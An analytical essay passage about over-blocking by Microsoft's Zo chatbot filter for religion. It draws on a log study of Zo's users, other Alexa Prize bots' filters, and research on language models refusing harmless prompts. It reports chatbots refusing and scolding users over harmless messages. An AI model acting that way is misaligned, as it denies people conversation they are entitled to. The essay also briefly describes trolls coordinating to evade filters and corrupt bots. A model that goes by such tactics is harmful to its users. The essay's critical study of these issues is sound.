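Later developers tried adding exceptions to their lists. *CASPR* (2021) describes a social chatbot built for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams, whose rules required bots to filter sensitive messages on a dozen subjects, including religion. The chatbot's developers wrote that treating every message containing a listed word as sensitive was "usually overkill". They made exceptions so that, for example, "James Bond" would no longer match the financial term "bond". A similar exception could let "Pakistan" through. It would not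 help with "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", because "Muslim" has its ordinary meaning there and the message does concern religion. The filter would have to judge whether the message was hostile.

### A hypothetical count of the errors

Suppose that Zo receives 10,000 messages naming a religion, of which 500 are hostile and 9,500 are harmless. A classifier, a program that sorts the messages into these two groups, catches 90 per cent of the hostile messages and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the harmless ones. All of these figures are invented.

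| Policy | Hostile messages let through | Harmless messages refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Block all | 0 | 9,500 |
| Block none | 500 | 0 |
| Use the classifier | 50 | 475 |

The classifier avoids 95 per cent of the mistaken refusals that a complete block would cause. But more than half of the 925 messages it blocks are harmless, because harmless messages outnumber hostile ones by nineteen to one. It makes 525 errors in total, compared with 500 if nothing were blocked.

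That total is a poor guide because the two errors do different amounts of harm. If a hostile message that gets through is *k* times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the total harm is 9,500 for blocking everything, 500*k* for blocking nothing, and 50*k* + 475 for the classifier. The classifier does less harm than no filter once *k* exceeds about 1.06. Blocking everything does less harm than the classifier only if *k* is greater than 180.5. Anyone who prefers the complete block on these figures must think that letting one hostile message through is worse than turning away 180 people who meant no harm.

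The calculation leaves out one advantage of the complete block, which is that it also prevents offensive answers to harmless messages on the blocked topic. A hostile message that gets through may still receive a bland answer, while a harmless one may receive an offensive answer, as the question about healthcare did. If Zo answered one in a hundred harmless messages about religion offensively, the 9,025 that the classifier let through would produce about 90 offensive answers. Even a perfect classifier of users' messages would not prevent these, because it would correctly let the harmless messages through. These figures are invented, and only Microsoft had the logs needed to replace them with real ones.

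## Who set off the filter, what it cost, and the alternatives

Brinkman and Grudin had those logs but used them to study why people talked to Zo, not how often it wrongly refused to answer. Their study still shows which kinds of user ran into the blocks most often. It also describes a group of lonely users much like the girls Stuart-Ulin worried about, and it is the best source on what Microsoft lost by filtering.

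### Reading 2,000 chat logs

About a million people chatted one-to-one with Zo between October 2016 and October 2017. The researchers sampled 2,000 of them, 500 from each of four channels: Facebook Messenger, Kik, GroupMe and GroupMe's direct messages. They redrew the sample until it was also balanced between early and late users and between different patterns of use. This makes the groups easier to compare, but the percentages apply to the sample, not to everyone who used Zo.

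Seven analysts and two programme managers read 100 complete logs and summed up each user's motive in a word or two. From these notes they built a list of seven main motives, such as conversation, companionship and trolling, with 18 subdivisions. Three judges then read each of the 2,000 logs and chose a motive. If they disagreed, more judges joined, up to seven. The judges did not agree on a motive for 133 people, or 6.6 per cent. Another 26 per cent had barely tried Zo, and the study sets them aside as "uninterested".

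Brinkman and Grudin treat the judges' success with the other 93 per cent as support for their categories, but it is less impressive than it sounds. The first three judges agreed on only 20 per cent of users, and 30 per cent needed six or seven judges. The paper also describes the target as three judges agreeing. If three votes out of seven were enough, some of the agreement would have been luck, since seven people choosing at random among eight labels (the seven motives and "uninterested") would produce three matching votes about 36 per cent of the time. The judges did far better than that, so the categories mean something, but the boundaries between them are unclear.

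Judges were commonly unsure whether a user was trolling, because trolls often pretended to have other motives while they looked for weaknesses. When judges disagreed, a minority often thought the user was a troll. The judges could read a person's entire history with Zo, while the block processor had little more than the latest message.

### Who met the blocks

The study compares how often each group's messages went to each of Zo's four processors. Blocks were most common among people who raged at Zo, people who wanted explicit sexual chat, and people who treated it as a girlfriend. Trolls set off fewer blocks, although the filter existed largely because of them. Brinkman and Grudin explain that trolls worked hard to avoid being blocked.

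Most of the blocks on raging and sexual users were probably correct. But the pattern suggests that the filter worked best against people who were not trying to get past it, including those who meant no harm. A user who mentions her bar mitzvah does not disguise the words, so a trigger list will stop her more reliably than it stops a determined antisemite.

The comparison does not show how many blocks each group caused in total. Abusive users make up 4 per cent of interested users in the paper's text but 10.1 per cent in its table, so neither figure is reliable. The researchers also did not sort the blocks into correct and mistaken ones.

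Blocking users did not always change their behavior. Some sexual users worked the refusals into their role play and treated Zo as a "tsundere", a character who is cold or hostile at first and gradually warms up. Raging users usually got angrier when Zo gave them a timeout, and kept cursing at it whether or not it replied.

Zo's polite deflections of sexual messages were a reasonable choice. *Let's Change the Subject* (2019), a study of how virtual assistants respond to sexual harassment, found that people consistently rated polite refusal highly. Their ratings of some other strategies depended on their age and the severity of the abuse. The study measured whether a reply seemed appropriate, not whether it stopped the harassment.

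### The users who wanted a friend

About 5.1 per cent of interested users, or roughly 70 people in the sample, came to Zo mainly for friendship. They wrote things like "Good morning!" and "What are you up to today?" They averaged about 188 exchanges each, compared with 60 for people who just wanted conversation. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that the users seeking friendship accounted for about one in seven exchanges with interested users.

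Like the users who discussed depression with Zo, many of them seemed young and isolated, and some reacted strongly to negative replies. They often complained that they had no friends and that their peers rejected and bullied them on social media. Brinkman and Grudin suggest that Zo gave them a safe outlet, a "friend" that always answered and was usually supportive.

The girls in Stuart-Ulin's Quartz essay were imaginary, but the logs show that bullied young people did confide in Zo and that an unfriendly reply could upset them. This makes her worry much more plausible but does not confirm it, because the researchers did not measure refusals by religion. They also do not say whether the upsetting replies were canned refusals or bad matches from the reply index. If a girl wrote that nobody liked her and Zo retrieved a joke, that could hurt her as much as a refusal, but changing the trigger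 list would not prevent it.

The people who relied on Zo most would also be the most likely to have a harmless message blocked, because they sent more messages. If each harmless message had an independent 1 in 200 chance of setting off the filter, an invented rate, someone who sent 60 would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one mistaken refusal, and someone who sent 188 would have a 61 per cent chance. The risk would be higher still for those who talked about their religion.

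The team let Zo discuss some painful subjects through what Brinkman and Grudin call an emotional companion feature, which mixed canned replies with open chat. They list depression, body image, menstruation and suicidal thoughts among its subjects, but not religion or racist bullying. The feature still shows that Zo's design allowed something between open conversation and a flat refusal, if staff had time to write it.

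### Trolls, staff and money

Staff monitored Zo's conversations with word clouds, which show the most common words in the largest type. When the name "Tay" suddenly grew, they realised that an attack had begun. This was the six-day campaign from 4chan and 8chan, which totalled almost 200,000 messages, an average of about 23 a minute.

As the attack went on, terms offensive to certain ethnic groups came to dominate the cloud. Some trolls had found that Zo handled these terms badly and had told the others. The team blocked words and phrases as they appeared. The trolls paused to plan, then resumed, and the team finally repelled them.

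An emergency like this could explain some of Zo's mistaken refusals. A team that has minutes to stop an attack will block words for ethnic and religious groups without considering who else uses them. Removing those blocks later is obviously risky and earns the team almost no credit. This is a guess, because Brinkman and Grudin do not say which triggers date from the attack.

Brinkman and Grudin write that creating and maintaining the safeguards was extremely costly and harmed the mental health of employees who worked on them, though they do not say how many employees were affected or how badly. Team members joined troll forums to learn what attacks to expect. Alt-right trolls threatened to identify Microsoft employees and publish their personal information. Once Zo could receive images, users sent it explicit photographs, and the analysts needed special training to deal with them.

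Stuart-Ulin's essay does not consider this burden on staff. A more precise filter might have required them to read even more abuse, since somebody has to decide which uses of a word are hostile. But staff checking blocked messages for innocent ones would have read messages about bar mitzvahs as well as slurs, which is probably easier than reading only abuse all day.

Trolls also led the team to withdraw a feature that offered a helpline link to users who expressed suicidal intentions. The trolls pretended to be in distress in order to send emergency services on false missions. Withdrawing the feature protected the victims of these hoaxes, but users who really were suicidal were no longer offered the link. Brinkman and Grudin do not say how many false alarms there were or whether the team considered a safer version.

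All this work went into a product for which Microsoft never found a source of revenue. Brinkman and Grudin give no sums and do not say that Zo closed because of money, but it must have been hard to argue for more staff to improve how a free chatbot talked about religion.

The team may also have put too much effort into the weekly games and other skills, which it believed were among Zo's main attractions. People who came mainly for the skills averaged only 40 exchanges, the lowest of the seven main groups. Brinkman and Grudin warn that this does not prove the games put people off, since people who liked Zo less may have been more likely to choose them. Even so, the team would probably have done better to take a few weeks from the games and check the trigger list for words like "bar mitzvah".

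### What other developers tried

Automat, which developed chatbots for businesses, tried to judge what users were doing rather than which words they used. Its co-founder Andy Mauro told Quartz that it had "troll models" to distinguish customers with a genuine, strongly worded request from people who swore at a bot for no reason. The bot answered the second group with a flat-mouthed emoji. Mauro said this worked really well, but gave no error rates.

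A system like this could in principle have let through "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", because the message isn't hostile. But Automat had an easier task than Microsoft. A customer who curses about a late parcel still mentions the parcel, which shows that the request is real. Zo was supposed to chat about almost anything, so its users' messages contained no such clue. If trained judges with complete logs could disagree about who was a troll, software working from a few lines would have made plenty of mistakes.

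Pandorabots focused on controlling what its bots could learn. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that they could remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything they would remember and use with everyone. Trolls organising through 4chan had tried several times to corrupt Mitsuku, the company's best-known bot, but had failed. The bot is now called Kuki and is owned by ICONIQ, a Pandorabots subsidiary. ICONIQ's *About Kuki's Design and Technical Implementation* says that Kuki relies mainly on replies written by hand. ICONIQ calls this method impervious to corruption, a strong claim for a company to make about its own product.

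Human approval would have prevented much of what went wrong with Tay. For Zo, this would have meant approving every pair in the reply index. At five seconds each, 80 million pairs would take one person about 111,000 hours, or more than 55 years of full-time work. A smaller index would have been manageable, since one person could approve two million pairs in less than a year and a half at that rate. ICONIQ says that Kuki has "millions of vetted possible replies", built up over a decade.

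Zo would have been less versatile with so few pairs, and more of its answers would have missed the point. But Microsoft could have allowed more talk about religion, because somebody would have read and approved every reply Zo might retrieve. Those replies still would not have been completely safe, because Zo could have matched a harmless one to the wrong question.

The CASPR team found that users of its Alexa Prize chatbot became frustrated when it blocked harmless messages. The team made exceptions for names and went through recorded conversations to list harmless phrases, including "oh my god" and "Chinese food". Microsoft had far more conversations to learn from, so it could have done the same for "bar mitzvah".

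CASPR's developers also trained a model to recognise factual questions, and treated all of them as harmless. This would let through "How many Muslims live in Canada?" but would not help someone describing her own life. It would also let through some insults, because a troll can easily phrase one as a factual question.

Another team in the competition had a similar problem. Cho, Shbita and colleagues (2021) reported in *Viola* that the offensive-speech classifier supplied with Amazon's toolkit was "too sensitive" and even flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart". They replaced it with Detoxify, an off-the-shelf program that scores language for toxicity, because it was more accurate on their test set. They do not report how Detoxify handled harmless mentions of religion. A classifier of this kind can make the same mistake as Zo if "Muslim" appears mostly in abusive messages in its training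 data.

Viola also used Detoxify to check its own candidate replies and discarded any that scored as offensive. It generated several for each message, so it usually had another to send. Zo also ranked several pairs, so with a similar check it could have rejected the remark about the Quran and moved on to the next response, but only if the classifier recognised an insult that contained no slur or swear word.

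Cho and colleagues applied the same threshold to users' messages and to the bot's replies. A stricter threshold for replies would make more sense, because discarding a harmless reply matters little when another is available, while rejecting a harmless message rebuffs the person who wrote it.

### Mistaken refusals by language models

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can also refuse harmless requests. Researchers call this over-refusal and test for it with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Testers must include harmful prompts too, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

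*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models, which refused between 0.26 and 40.70 per cent of harmless prompts. These refusal rates had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful prompts (*r* = −0.032), so refusing more harmless prompts did not indicate a safer model. Many of the mistaken refusals involved political disagreement or socially sensitive topics. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts and found the classic test sets "close to saturated", meaning that they are becoming too easy.

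Some researchers also grade how a model refuses. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale, and its worst grade includes scolding the user and ending the conversation, both of which Zo did.

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed the principle that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion and encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the instruction to represent significant viewpoints fairly "without imposing an editorial stance". Under these principles, models can discuss religion and politics, within limits on causing harm.

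OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a new subsection on how models should use the conversation and other context to understand what a person wants.
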